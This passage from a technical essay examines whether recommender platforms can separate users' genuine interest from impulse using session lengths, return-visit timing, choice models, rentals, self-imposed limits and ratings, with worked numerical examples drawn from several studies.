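| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.7 | User stays away | 1.7 |
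| 0.9 | 11 | User stays away | User stays away |

When value is fixed, raising moreishness from 0 to 0.8 triples the length of a session but eliminates the user's gain. A further increase leads the user to delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and it would baffle a platform that had taken each increase in engagement as a sign of satisfaction. They prove that on both of these kinds of manifold, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, because the platform keeps increasing engagement until the visit is barely worth making.

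A blanket rule against moreish content would be a mistake. On the manifold where value rises along with moreishness, utility peaks at $p = 0.5$. Up to that point, sessions get longer and users get happier, so some increase in moreishness is worth accepting for the better items that come with it.

A platform can move around a manifold by mixing content. If it draws each item at random from several sources, the feed's $p$, $q$ and $v$ are the weighted averages of theirs. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span. Suppose such reminders replace a tenth of the items, have no moreishness or value, and never end system 2's interest. Counting the reminders, the hooked user's sessions shrink from 6 items to 4.8, and utility rises from 1 to 2.2. The interested user's sessions lengthen from 6 items to 6.4, and utility falls from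 11.5 to 11.1.

Autoplay should push $p$ the other way, by making it less likely that system 2 regains control. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested how the feature affects viewing. Half of the 76 participants turned it off, and their sessions became about 18 minutes shorter, according to the UChicago News article *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*. If switching off autoplay changes only $p$, all of those minutes were unwanted. But having to start the next episode by hand may also put off some people who would have enjoyed it.

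### When is it safe to maximise engagement?

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must be more moreish than the best content, have a longer span and a lower value, or both. If it is no more moreish, the unwanted phase of the session is no longer than it would be with the best content, so the extra length must come from the wanted phase. If those wanted items were worth at least as much as the best content's, the user would be better off than with the best content, which is impossible. The items must therefore be worth less.

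Content with a longer span and lower value can lengthen a session while reducing the user's utility, even without impulse. Suppose one tutorial, worth 6, answers a user's question completely, while a padded series takes four videos worth 2 each to answer it. With $W = 1$ and no moreishness, the tutorial gives a utility of 5 and the series gives 4, but the series keeps the user four times as long.

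There is also a guarantee for manifolds where neither problem is serious. Suppose no content has a moreishness above $\bar p$, and all values lie within $\varepsilon$ of some $v_0$. Let $L$ be the expected session length with the content that is best for the user. By maximising engagement, the platform then costs the user at most

$$2\varepsilon L + \frac{\bar p\,(v_0 + \varepsilon)}{1 - \bar p}.$$

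With $L = 6$, $v_0 = 3$ and $W = 1$, if $\bar p$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1, the user loses at most about 1.5 out of a utility of about 12. If $\bar p$ is 0.8 instead, the limit is 13.6, which is more than the user's total utility. Span can vary freely without weakening the guarantee, so engagement is a good target when items differ mainly in how long people want to continue with them.

Session lengths can rarely confirm that these conditions hold. Because the two numbers in its estimated pair can be swapped, a platform can be sure that $p$ is at most 0.1 only if both numbers are at most 0.1. Sessions would then average no more than 1.2 items. If the average is higher, at least one explanation that fits the session lengths is that the feed is moreish.

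Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to screens that offer several recommendations at once. More options improve the best choice available to system 2, but each thumbnail is another chance to hook system 1. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten does is 65%. Maximising engagement therefore tends to produce screens with too many options. In one of their examples, though, the best number for the user is two and the most engaging number is one, because a user with two options becomes choosier and sometimes leaves at once.

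### Comparing satisfaction after long and short sessions

Suppose the platform asks users how worthwhile a session was, and the answers measure utility, perhaps with some noise. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the relation between the answers and session length can help to distinguish the interested user from the hooked one. For a session of $t$ items,

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid T = t] = v\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid T = t] - Wt.$$

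If $p = q$, wanted and unwanted items are equally likely to account for the extra length, so each further item adds $v/2 - W$ on average. Utility then rises with length if $v > 2W$ and falls if $v < 2W$. If $q > p$, a very long session is probably long because the user stayed interested, and utility eventually rises with length. It rises from the start if $v > 2W$. If $p > q$, utility eventually falls with length, and it falls from the start if $v < 2W$.

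With the numbers from the earlier example, the average utilities are:

| Items in session | Interested user | Hooked user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 19.5 | −1.0 |
| 20 | 44.2 | −10.7 |

The hooked user's utility has a small rise followed by a long fall, which suggests content that is valuable but too moreish. A platform that saw only rising utility should be more careful about drawing a conclusion, because sessions may end before the fall begins. If $p$ were 0.8 and $q$ were 0.79, with the same $v$ and $W$, utility would start to fall only after more than 100 items, and almost no session would last that long.

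A rising slope also doesn't mean that lengthening sessions will help. The slope compares sessions on the same feed, whereas a redesign changes the feed. Suppose a redesign raises the moreishness of the interested user's content from 0 to 0.5. Longer sessions go with higher utility both before and after the redesign, but the redesign lengthens the average session from 5 items to 6 and lowers utility from 12.5 to 11.5.

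Asking people how long they had meant to stay is more direct. The interested user wants 5 of the 6 items and the hooked user wants 2, so the difference reveals $p$. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising unwanted time alone, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted time.

Field studies support looking at this difference. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people for a week and asked them about each of 1,445 social media sessions just after it ended. Regret correlated at 0.48 with staying longer than intended, but at only 0.20 with the session's length. When they put both into one regression, the coefficient for length fell from 0.36 to 0.18, while the coefficient for overstaying hardly changed. They also cite a study by Lukoff and colleagues of 86,402 sessions of app use, in which length predicted neither how meaningful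 nor how problematic a session felt.

This is roughly what one would expect if people regret the unwanted phase and not the whole session. But participants reported their original intentions after the session, in the same survey as their regret, and someone who regrets an hour of scrolling may well wrongly remember having planned ten minutes. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, avoided some of this problem by asking 17 people about their intentions in real time and about their regret at the end of the day. People regretted unintended use the most, and they regretted sessions slightly more when they strayed from what they had planned. Session length was also a significant predictor of regret.

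The hooked user may regret four of the six items and still be better off for having visited, so regret isn't the same as low utility either.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that every item is drawn independently from the same distribution. The standard deviation of session length is then smaller than the mean for any single pair of $p$ and $q$. In the example, the standard deviation is 4.7 and the mean is 6. In the data of Ahmed and colleagues, the standard deviation is 13.4 minutes and the mean is 6.1. These figures make it implausible that a single pair describes everybody. They don't refute the model for one person on one feed, because the sessions come from different people and apps, and items vary in duration. Allowing for several kinds of session, each with its own pair, makes identification harder, because $p$ and $q$ can be swapped separately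 in each pair. Ten kinds would give 1,024 explanations of the same session lengths.

Real feeds also respond to what the user does. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies an algorithm that learns a user's type from which items the user engages with. System 2 decides whether to engage, and system 1 decides for how long. If other users' behaviour inclines the algorithm towards tempting items, a user who would rather see something else has to turn those items down, losing whatever they are worth, until the feed changes. Let $r_b$ be the reward from the better item and $r_a$ the reward from the tempting one. Refusing is worthwhile only for a user who looks further ahead than

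$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

steps. With rewards of 10 and 8, the user must look more than five steps ahead. A less patient user engages with everything, and can look to the algorithm just like someone who prefers the tempting items. A button for showing disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If it costs the user 1 and the tempting item holds people twice as long as the better one, the threshold drops to 3.5 steps.

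The ambiguity between interest and impulse depends partly on the assumption that system 2 loses interest suddenly and at random. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which each item is worth a constant fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. They describe the user's behaviour as qualitatively similar, but the ambiguity partly disappears. System 2 now wants to continue up to a fixed point, after which the session ends as soon as system 1 no longer wants to continue. With $\gamma = 0.8$, $p = 0.5$, $v = 3.5$ and $W = 1$, every session lasts at least five items, and from then on half of the remaining sessions end at each item. The platform could infer $p$ directly from that rate. A platform would therefore need some reason to believe one model or the other before drawing conclusions from its logs.

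Moreishness may change as people use a platform. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the source of the screen-time limits that Brown cites, finds that temporary payments for using social media less still had effects after the payments ended. This suggests habit formation, which the fixed $p$ leaves out. Moreishness may also change within a session. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) fits an economic model of addiction to the logs of two short-video datasets. It finds that accumulated watch time at first strengthens the response to the next video, before fatigue sets in. However, it measures utility as the predicted click rate plus the share of the video watched, which could rise because the videos are becoming more enjoyable or because the user is finding it harder to stop. Watch time also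 enters both sides of the regression, so part of the relationship follows from how the variables are defined.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that system 2 foresees all this. The user only needs to know how worthwhile a typical visit is, not $p$ and $q$, and people could learn that from experience. But Allcott and colleagues found that their participants paid little attention to habit formation and were partly unaware of their self-control problems, which the researchers estimated, using a model, to cause 31% of social media use. Suppose the hooked user's items are worth 2.5 instead of 3.5. A visit now has an expected utility of −1, and a user who understood this would stay away. A user who believes that $p$ is 0.7 when it is actually 0.8 expects a gain of 0.67 and keeps coming. The sudden exit in the model protects users from feeds that make them worse off than not visiting, but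 people who misjudge themselves lose that protection.

Finally, all these utilities rest on the normative assumption that only what system 2 values counts. Someone might object that system 1's enjoyment of the unwanted items should count too. If each unwanted item were worth 1 to the user, it would make up for the time it takes, and the hooked user's session would be worth 5 instead of 1, while the interested user's would be worth 12.5. The two sessions would be worth the same only if an unwanted item were worth 3.5, as much as a wanted one.

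## Can return visits and choices over time reveal impulse?

A platform can't separate interest from impulse by looking at when people stop, but it also records when they come back. Autoplay can't hold someone who has closed the app, and the reasons for opening it again may fade at different speeds. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build a model on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders* and prove that, under certain conditions, a platform can use the timing of visits to tell a short-lived pull from a lasting one.

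### Visits that trigger visits

Their starting point is the *Hawkes process*, a model of events in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as earthquakes do with aftershocks. In its simplest form, a user's visit rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} a\,r\,e^{-r(t-t')},$$

where $\mu$ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway and the sum runs over all earlier visits $t'$. Each visit raises the rate by $ar$, and this increase then decays at speed $r$. Added up over time it comes to $a$, the average number of further visits that one visit directly triggers. Suppose a user makes three unprompted visits in ten days and $a$ is 0.5. Since triggered visits trigger others, the average total is six.

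In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, only system 2 decides whether to open the app. Agarwal and colleagues let both systems bring the user back, so each visit has two effects, one fast and one slow:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left( a_F\,r_F\,e^{-r_F(t-t')} + a_S\,r_S\,e^{-r_S(t-t')} \right), \qquad r_F > r_S.$$

They attribute the fast effect to system 1 and the slow effect to system 2. The strengths $a_F$ and $a_S$ depend on what the user saw during the visit. A list of numbers $v$ describes the average content of the session, and the user has two lists of the same length, $p_F$ for moreishness and $p_S$ for utility. In the version they simulate,

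$$a_F = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + v^\top p_F), \qquad a_S = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + v^\top p_S).$$

Both strengths lie between 0 and 0.5. A session that doesn't interest the user, with both inner products at zero, still triggers a quarter of a visit on average through each channel. No session can push the visit rate below $\mu$, so the model cannot represent a user who stays away for a week because an evening of gossip annoyed them.

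### Separating two decay rates

Suppose $r_F = 4$ and $r_S = 1$ per day, and compare two sessions that trigger the same number of visits:

| | Gossip session | News session |
|---|---|---|
| Visits triggered by the fast effect | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Visits triggered by the slow effect | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of these within a day | 91% | 70% |

We can tell the two sessions apart by the timing of the visits they trigger, but not by the number. After two days, the fast effect makes up less than 4% of the gossip session's remaining influence, so the rate at which that influence declines reveals $r_S$ and its height on the curve reveals $a_S$. Subtracting the slow effect from the whole curve leaves the fast one.

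This works for any two exponentials with different decay rates. If two such sums agree at every moment, their slowest terms must have the same rate and weight, because otherwise the sums would eventually differ. Subtracting those terms shows that the faster ones must match too. Agarwal and colleagues get the same result by rescaling the curve into a mixture of two exponential distributions, which Henry Teicher proved identifiable in 1961.

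The remaining step is to recover the user's two lists, $p_F$ and $p_S$. The published proof is hard to follow here because it uses one variable for both the date of a session and the time since it. It is easier to consider one kind of session at a time. The return curve for sessions with content $v$ gives $a_S$, and hence $v^\top p_S$, which provides one linear equation in the entries of $p_S$. If $p_S$ has ten entries, ten sufficiently different kinds of session determine it. In practice, the curves of successive visits overlap, so the platform would search for the parameters that make the recorded visit times most probable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that these estimates converge on the true values as the data grow.

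### Conditions on the feed

The proof requires the platform to know the numbers that describe each item. Agarwal and colleagues think this is reasonable because platforms can use item attributes, audio and images, and engagement data. But these numbers must cover whatever matters to the user. If they record that two articles are about the same politician but not that one has a lurid headline, the model will assign both articles the same moreishness and utility.

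The mix of content must also vary enough between sessions. If a user's feed has always contained equal parts sport and gossip, return visits reveal the effect of that mix but not the effect of sport or gossip separately. The proof also assumes that there is at least one period during which the user would see the same items no matter when they arrived, such as before a feed refreshes.

Real feeds are most likely to break the condition that session content must not depend on when the user visited in the past. Content may depend on the user's fixed tastes or on chance, but an adaptive recommender also reacts to visits. This can distort the model's estimates when something unrecorded affects both earlier and later visits. Suppose a user has a week off work and opens the app far more than usual. The platform responds by showing longer documentaries. The user keeps coming back because of the holiday,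 but the model attributes the visits to the documentaries. When content depends on past visits, the estimates may still be accurate, but the theorem no longer guarantees them.

A constant base rate $\mu$ causes a similar problem. Someone who checks the news at eight every morning visits at regular intervals, and each visit can look as if it triggered the next. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting $\mu$ vary with time to handle such patterns. They also acknowledge that a change in the recommendation policy or in the user's tastes could distort the model's estimates.

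### Tests on simulated users

So far they have tested the method only on synthetic data. They simulated one user at a time, with 1,000 items described by ten numbers each, a base rate of 0.3, and decay rates of 4 and 1. Each session contained one to six randomly chosen items, which satisfies the condition on content by design. The parameter estimates became more accurate as the number of sessions grew.

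They then varied the gap between the two decay rates. When the rates were equal, the estimates of $p_F$ and $p_S$ were very poor, although those of the base rate and the decay rates were reasonable. The errors fell as the gap widened, then levelled off once the rates reached about 4 against 1. This experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that much data. Agarwal and colleagues mention that a platform could pool data from users who behave very similarly, but it would have to assume that those users also have similar decay rates and tastes.

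In another test, they recommended the ten items with the highest estimated utility and compared them with the ten that scored highest on utility and moreishness combined, their stand-in for engagement. The first method reached the maximum utility of 0.5 per session. The second fell to almost half of that as soon as utility and moreishness were slightly opposed. The drop is this large in large part because the simulated items cluster around ten directions, so a slight opposition is enough to move all ten recommendations from the useful cluster to the moreish one. The items in the moreish cluster have an inner product of about zero with the user's utility list, and the formula for $a_S$ gives them 0.25.

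These tests show that the estimation method works when people behave as the model assumes. They can't provide evidence that people do.

Even in the model, platforms should not maximise return visits. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making sessions moreish enough for the fast effect to keep bringing people back. Maximising total utility over time has a related problem. With a base rate of 0.3 visits a day, content with $a_S = 0.5$ and $a_F = 0$ leads to 0.6 visits a day and a daily utility of 0.3. Content with both strengths at 0.4 leads to 1.5 visits a day and a daily utility of 0.6. The second total is twice as high, although each session gives the user less utility and the calculation leaves out what else the user could have done with the time.

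### Is the slow effect utility?

The theorem separates a fast effect from a slow one, but calling the slow one utility is an assumption that no record of visits could contradict. One user might come back within hours on impulse, and over the next few days because the content was worthwhile. Another might come back within hours to follow an election count they care about, and over the next few days out of a habit they would like to break. If the strengths and decay rates are the same for both users, so is the distribution of visits. A recommender that promotes whatever has the largest slow effect would serve the first user well but reinforce the second user's habit. The single-session model had the same ambiguity, since moreishness and span could be swapped, whereas here the assumption that utility is the slower effect resolves it.

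Agarwal and colleagues support the assumption by arguing that people get bored with sessions that offer them nothing of value, and by citing earlier research that links utility to long-term retention. They expect return times to give better "directional" information about utility than engagement does, at least in aggregate. That is plausible, but there are exceptions in both directions. A tutorial on fixing a tap may be the most useful video someone watches all year and give them no reason to return.

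Habit is the more serious exception. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, run in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults, Allcott and colleagues found that temporary payments to reduce use had a lasting effect, which they attribute to habit. But the slow effect in the Hawkes model would produce the same pattern, because fewer visits during the payments would trigger fewer visits afterwards. The lasting effect would count as habit under one model and as utility under the other, so it can't by itself show which is right.

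If habit and utility fade at the same speed, the platform sees only their sum in the slow effect and can't separate them, just as clicks in the logit model reveal only the sum of utility and bias. If they fade at different speeds, there are three exponentials, which a platform could in principle separate with enough data, but it would still have to decide which of the two slower ones to call utility.

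Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction, in which a user's presence may no longer depend on how earlier sessions went. Addiction that doesn't depend on content at all may distort the estimates least. If someone opens the app forty times a day whatever it shows, the model can absorb those visits into a high base rate without attributing them to any item. A habit that some content strengthens more than other content is more misleading, because the model then attributes utility to that content.

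### Patience and taste

The timing of choices matters in another way. A user who watches a video at midnight and is tired the next day has traded one for the other, and how they make such trades might reveal whether they are impulsive. Economists study trades of this kind with *dynamic discrete choice models*, in which a person's choice today affects the situation they face tomorrow. If the person is in situation $x$, option $i$ has the value

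$$v_i(x) = u_i(x) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j \left(v_j(x') + \varepsilon_j\right) \,\middle|\, x, i\right],$$

where $x'$ is tomorrow's situation, $\varepsilon_j$ is noise and $\delta$, the *discount factor*, is the weight of tomorrow relative to today.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, show that choices reveal little about the discount factor $\delta$. They assume that people know the true probabilities of each choice's consequences. Even then, for any discount factor, any distribution of the noise and any utilities for one reference option, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data. A user who cares about the future can therefore make the same choices as one who ignores it but has different tastes. If people also differ in lasting, unrecorded ways, the data determine even less.

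An *exclusion restriction* can help. It assumes that some feature of the situation affects the future but not today's enjoyment. Suppose a user is one episode behind on a series. On ordinary nights they watch that episode 50% of the time. On the night before a new episode comes out, they watch it 69% of the time, presumably to be ready for the next one. The log odds of watching, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 0.8 higher on that night.

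To find $\delta$, we also need to know how much being ready is worth. With logit noise, and if closing the app always has a utility of zero, tomorrow's visit is worth $-\ln s$ to the user, apart from a constant, where $s$ is the probability that they close the app without watching anything. Suppose $s$ is 10% when they are up to date and a new episode is waiting, and 50% otherwise. Being ready is then worth $\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.1 \approx 1.61$, and

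$$\delta = \frac{0.8}{1.61} \approx 0.5.$$

The user gives tomorrow half the weight of today, provided that the approaching release doesn't make tonight's episode more enjoyable in itself, as it might if everyone is talking about the series that week. The estimate also depends on the assumption that closing the app always has a utility of zero, which the choices can't test.

### Impatient or impulsive?

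A discount factor of 0.5 doesn't yet mean that the user is impulsive. Impulse in this sense is *present bias*, which gives the present extra weight over every later time. The usual formula for it values a stream of utilities at

$$u_0 + \beta\left(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \dots\right),$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a stronger bias towards the present. If $\beta$ is 1, the person may be impatient but sticks to their plans. The series example gives only the product $\beta\delta$, which could be 0.5 for either reason. Consider again the late-night video that brings 5 units of enjoyment at once and 8 units of tiredness the next day:

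| | Impulsive user ($\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 1$) | Impatient user ($\beta = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Value at midnight | 1 | 1 |
| Value one day before | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan | Not to watch | To watch |

Both users watch the video, but only the impulsive one had planned not to. A recommender designed to respect users' plans therefore needs separate estimates of $\beta$ and $\delta$.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) examines when choices can reveal both $\beta$ and $\delta$. Without further assumptions they can't, because some set of utilities fits the data whatever values $\beta$ and $\delta$ take. Identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions and at least three periods of data. With only two periods, the person weighs now against later once, so $\beta$ and $\delta$ appear only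 as a product. A third period helps because the person's first choice then also depends on how they expect to weigh the second period against the third, and on whether they approve of that weighting.

Even two restrictions may leave several answers. In a model without an end date, the number of pairs that fit can be as large as the square of the number of possible situations. Abbring and colleagues apply the method to margarine purchases, with 120 combinations of prices and brand loyalty, so two restrictions could leave up to 14,400 pairs. But they have many more than two restrictions, because a rival brand's price helps to predict future prices without changing how much someone enjoys their own brand today. This gives them about 3,400 usable comparisons.

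Precision is a bigger obstacle. $\beta$ and $\delta$ have nearly the same effect in the equations, so a realistic amount of data gives a good estimate of their product but poor estimates of each separately. An earlier analysis of the same margarine purchases, which assumed no present bias, put the weekly discount factor at 0.41. Taken literally, that figure means shoppers gave a benefit four weeks away less than 3% of the weight of one today. Present bias could also produce such a low figure, as could shoppers not thinking about future margarine prices.

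The method also assumes that people correctly foresee their own present bias, which economists call being *sophisticated*. Abbring and colleagues say that the method doesn't readily extend to people who are partly *naive* about their bias, as participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment seem to have been. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, identifies both parameters and the utilities from how choices change over time, but again only for sophisticated people, and in a model with a final period. A social media feed has no final period, though an expiring subscription or a film about to leave the catalogue might come closer to having one.

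Abbring and colleagues conclude that it would be better to look for *preference reversals*, where someone plans one thing and then does another, or for people who restrict their own future choices. Reversals can be ambiguous too. Someone who plans to watch a documentary on Saturday and then picks a comedy may have given in to temptation, or may have had a harder week than they expected.

### Inferring temptation from a detour

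In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) try to infer preferences and biases together. They simulate people walking through a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut shop and she ends up there. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop. If both prefer the cafe from a distance but find donuts tempting up close, Alice is naive because she doesn't foresee the temptation, and Beth is sophisticated because she does. The routes reveal more than the final choices, since Alice had no reason to walk towards the cafe if she wanted donuts all along, and Beth's detour would waste time if she didn't expect to be tempted.

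A person in this model divides the value of an outcome $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where a larger $k$ means steeper discounting. The learner uses the observed steps to update the probability of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, noise, $k$ and type of person. In one test, the same person ends up at the donut shop twice and takes the detour to the cafe once. A model without temptation infers that they prefer donuts, while the full model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the cafe.

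That figure depends on the probabilities the learner starts with. Evans and colleagues report that it rises if they make very noisy behaviour less probable, because noise is the main alternative explanation for the detour. They also asked 50 people the same question, and 54% chose the cafe. They present this as agreement with the model, but 27 people against 23 is hard to distinguish from an even split.

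Two other experiments asked people to explain what Alice and Beth did. In one, 120 participants first saw evidence that the person liked the cafe and knew the area, and then rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation. In the other, 71 participants without that background more often suggested that Alice didn't know about a closer donut shop, or that Beth had been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The model's three most probable explanations were the same as the participants'. This is some evidence that the model's inferences resemble people's, but people may be wrong about each other, and Evans and colleagues want future work to find a better standard than human judgment.

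On a platform, a case like Alice's walk might be a user who searches for a lecture, opens it and leaves after a minute for a gossip clip in the sidebar. The search is evidence that the user meant to watch the lecture. But as with Alice, a false belief could explain the switch equally well, since the user may have expected the lecture to be more interesting than it was.

### Films that people rent and don't watch

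*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) reports field evidence of such reversals among 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. They rented 101,545 DVDs between March and June 2006. Each customer kept a ranked list of films to rent and could have three at a time, for as long as they liked, without late fees. The list records what customers chose to watch in the future, while the order in which they returned the films suggests what they felt like watching on the night.

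To classify the films, 145 people rated a sample of 500 on how far each was a "should" film, with long-term benefits, or a "want" film, with immediate ones. The researchers used these ratings to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue, based on genre, age and similar features. *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, scored highest as a "should" film. The model predicted that the same customer would keep it about a day and a half (17%) longer than the science fiction thriller *Alien vs. Predator*.

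The researchers also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the films in reverse order in 13.3% of the pairs where the film rented first was more of a "should" film, and in 11.3% of the others. This gap is small but in the direction that present bias predicts. If the first rate had also been 11.3%, about 85% of the reversals in that group would still have happened. Milkman and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, since in many pairs the customer may have watched the first film before the second arrived. Even so, a single reversal reveals very little about a particular customer.

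The researchers also consider whether people kept highbrow films longer because they liked them more, but such films were less popular on average, and allowing for popularity made little difference. Customers might instead have kept a serious film in reserve for the rare evening when they wanted one, which would be rational. The researchers argue that people would not unlearn a sensible strategy, yet the effect was about 38% smaller for customers whose rental experience was one standard deviation above average. This isn't decisive, because experienced customers also know that a replacement arrives within days, so they have less need of a reserve. In a separate survey of 121 people who had returned films in this order, 64.5% said the "want" film had been more appealing at the moment of choice, but 31.4% gave the reserve explanation.

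A streaming service could similarly compare what users save to a list with what they play. But a saved film is probably weaker evidence of a plan, because users give up nothing to save it, whereas a Quickflix customer gave up one of three places for a film.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Users give more direct evidence of impulse when they restrict their own future choices, because a user who is merely impatient gains nothing from doing so. In the midnight example, only the impulsive user would want the app locked after eleven. The self-imposed limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment are evidence of this kind.

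The absence of a limit is harder to interpret. People who don't foresee their own impulses see no need to set one, so counting limits will miss the most naive users. Allcott and colleagues therefore estimate the total effect of self-control problems with a model of habit and temptation that uses the limits, the payments, and evidence of what people expected of themselves. Their estimate, 31% of social media use, is an average over many people and several platforms, so a recommender can't use it to tell which videos a particular user would rather not have watched.

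Limits could still test the assumption behind the Hawkes model. Suppose a platform let users block particular topics or hours in advance. If the slow effect mostly reflects utility, users should seldom block the content that keeps bringing them back days later. If they often block it, the slow effect is at least partly habit, and a recommender that ranks items by that effect would promote what users are trying to avoid.

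## Do ratings and surveys reveal what choices hide?

*Explicit feedback* is what users say about items through ratings, surveys or controls, such as giving a film two stars or blocking a topic, as opposed to what they consume. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to explicit feedback, but users may follow a different decision rule when they give it than when they click, and a platform can learn more from two actions with different biases than from one.

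### Two mixtures of the same ingredients

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two values for each user. *Enrichment*, $u$, is what the user gets out of consuming the item, and it plays the part of utility. *Temptation*, $v$, is the item's immediate appeal, apart from any enrichment. Choices and ratings both depend on a weighted average of the two, but with different weights:

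$$c = \lambda_C u + (1-\lambda_C)\,v, \qquad f = \lambda_F u + (1-\lambda_F)\,v.$$

The user consumes the available option with the highest choice score $c$, then gives it a rating that rises with its feedback score $f$. The weights lie between 0 and 1. The model's main assumption is that $\lambda_F > \lambda_C$, since people usually reflect more when rating something than when picking it.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $f - c = (\lambda_F - \lambda_C)(u - v)$. Since $f$ also equals $u - (1-\lambda_F)(u-v)$, we can eliminate $v$:

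$$u = f + k\,(f - c), \qquad k = \frac{1-\lambda_F}{\lambda_F - \lambda_C}.$$

A rating still contains some temptation. Moving from the choice score to the feedback score removes part of it, and $k$ is how much further in the same direction we have to go to remove the rest. Agan and colleagues' proposal for comparing clicks with saves works in much the same way and has the same weakness, because nobody observes $k$. Consider two items:

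| Item | Choice score $c$ | Feedback score $f$ | Enrichment if $k = 0$ | Enrichment if $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

If ratings reflect enrichment alone, $k$ is 0 and A is better for the user. If enrichment has a weight of 0.75 in ratings and 0.25 in choices, $k$ is 0.5 and B is better. The order changes at $k = 0.2$, and the scores fit values of $k$ on either side equally well. But if the user rates one item higher than another and finds it less attractive when choosing, the higher-rated item is more enriching for every possible $k$.

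### Can patterns across users settle the weights?

When we consider each item separately, the ranking therefore depends on weights we do not observe. But Anwar and colleagues also assume that tastes have the simple structure of matrix factorization, with $d$ numbers per user and per item for enrichment and a separate set of $d$ for temptation. This structure can in principle determine the weights, although they do not prove that it does. Their appendix proves a recommendation rule, lists the simulation settings and repeats the simulations with less regular data.

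Suppose the platform knows every choice and feedback score exactly, and all users share the same $k$. For each candidate $k$, it can calculate a table of enrichment with a row for each user and a column for each item. The right $k$ gives a table of rank $d$, which means that $d$ numbers per user and per item are enough to reproduce it. A wrong $k$ leaves some temptation in the table, so reproducing it takes both the enrichment numbers and the temptation numbers. The model fixes each user's first number at 1 in both sets, so the rank is at most $2d-1$. In the researchers' simulations $d$ is 3, so the right $k$ would give a rank of 3 and a wrong one would generally give 5. Only one other $k$ gives a rank of 3, by swapping enrichment with temptation, and the assumption that ratings give more weight to enrichment excludes it.

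This doesn't work if $d$ is 1, because both ranks are then 1. It also fails if every taste for enrichment comes with a temptation in fixed proportion to it, for example if users who get more enrichment from documentaries are proportionately more tempted by thrillers. The second set of user numbers then adds nothing to the first. The platform also has to know $d$. If it allows five numbers when only three are needed, wrong values of $k$ fit perfectly too. Real platforms choose $d$ by how well it predicts noisy data, so their estimate of $k$ would depend on small differences in fit. Similarly, whether Hess and Rose's travellers seemed to differ in noise depended on the shape the researchers assumed for the distribution of tastes.

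### Recommending something the user will accept

Knowing how much an item would enrich a user isn't enough to make a good recommendation, because the user may ignore the item. One of the three researchers once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's old DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

The model therefore gives the user an *outside option* in every round, such as another app, sleep or revising for an exam. The platform doesn't know which one is available, only that its choice score has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An item with choice score $c$ beats it with probability $q = \Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If outside options have an average enrichment of $\bar u_o$, recommending the item gives the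 user an expected enrichment of

$$q\,u + (1-q)\,\bar u_o.$$

Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with all this information does best if, in each round, it recommends the remaining item with the highest figure.

With $k = 0.5$, $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the user accepts item A 84% of the time and item B 31% of the time. If outside options are worth 2 on average, because the user would otherwise scroll through something worse, recommending A yields 5.4 and recommending B yields 3.5. A is the better recommendation even though B is more enriching. If outside options are worth 8, because the user has an exam tomorrow, A yields 6.3 and B yields 7.6. B is now better because the user will probably ignore it, and recommending nothing would be better still.

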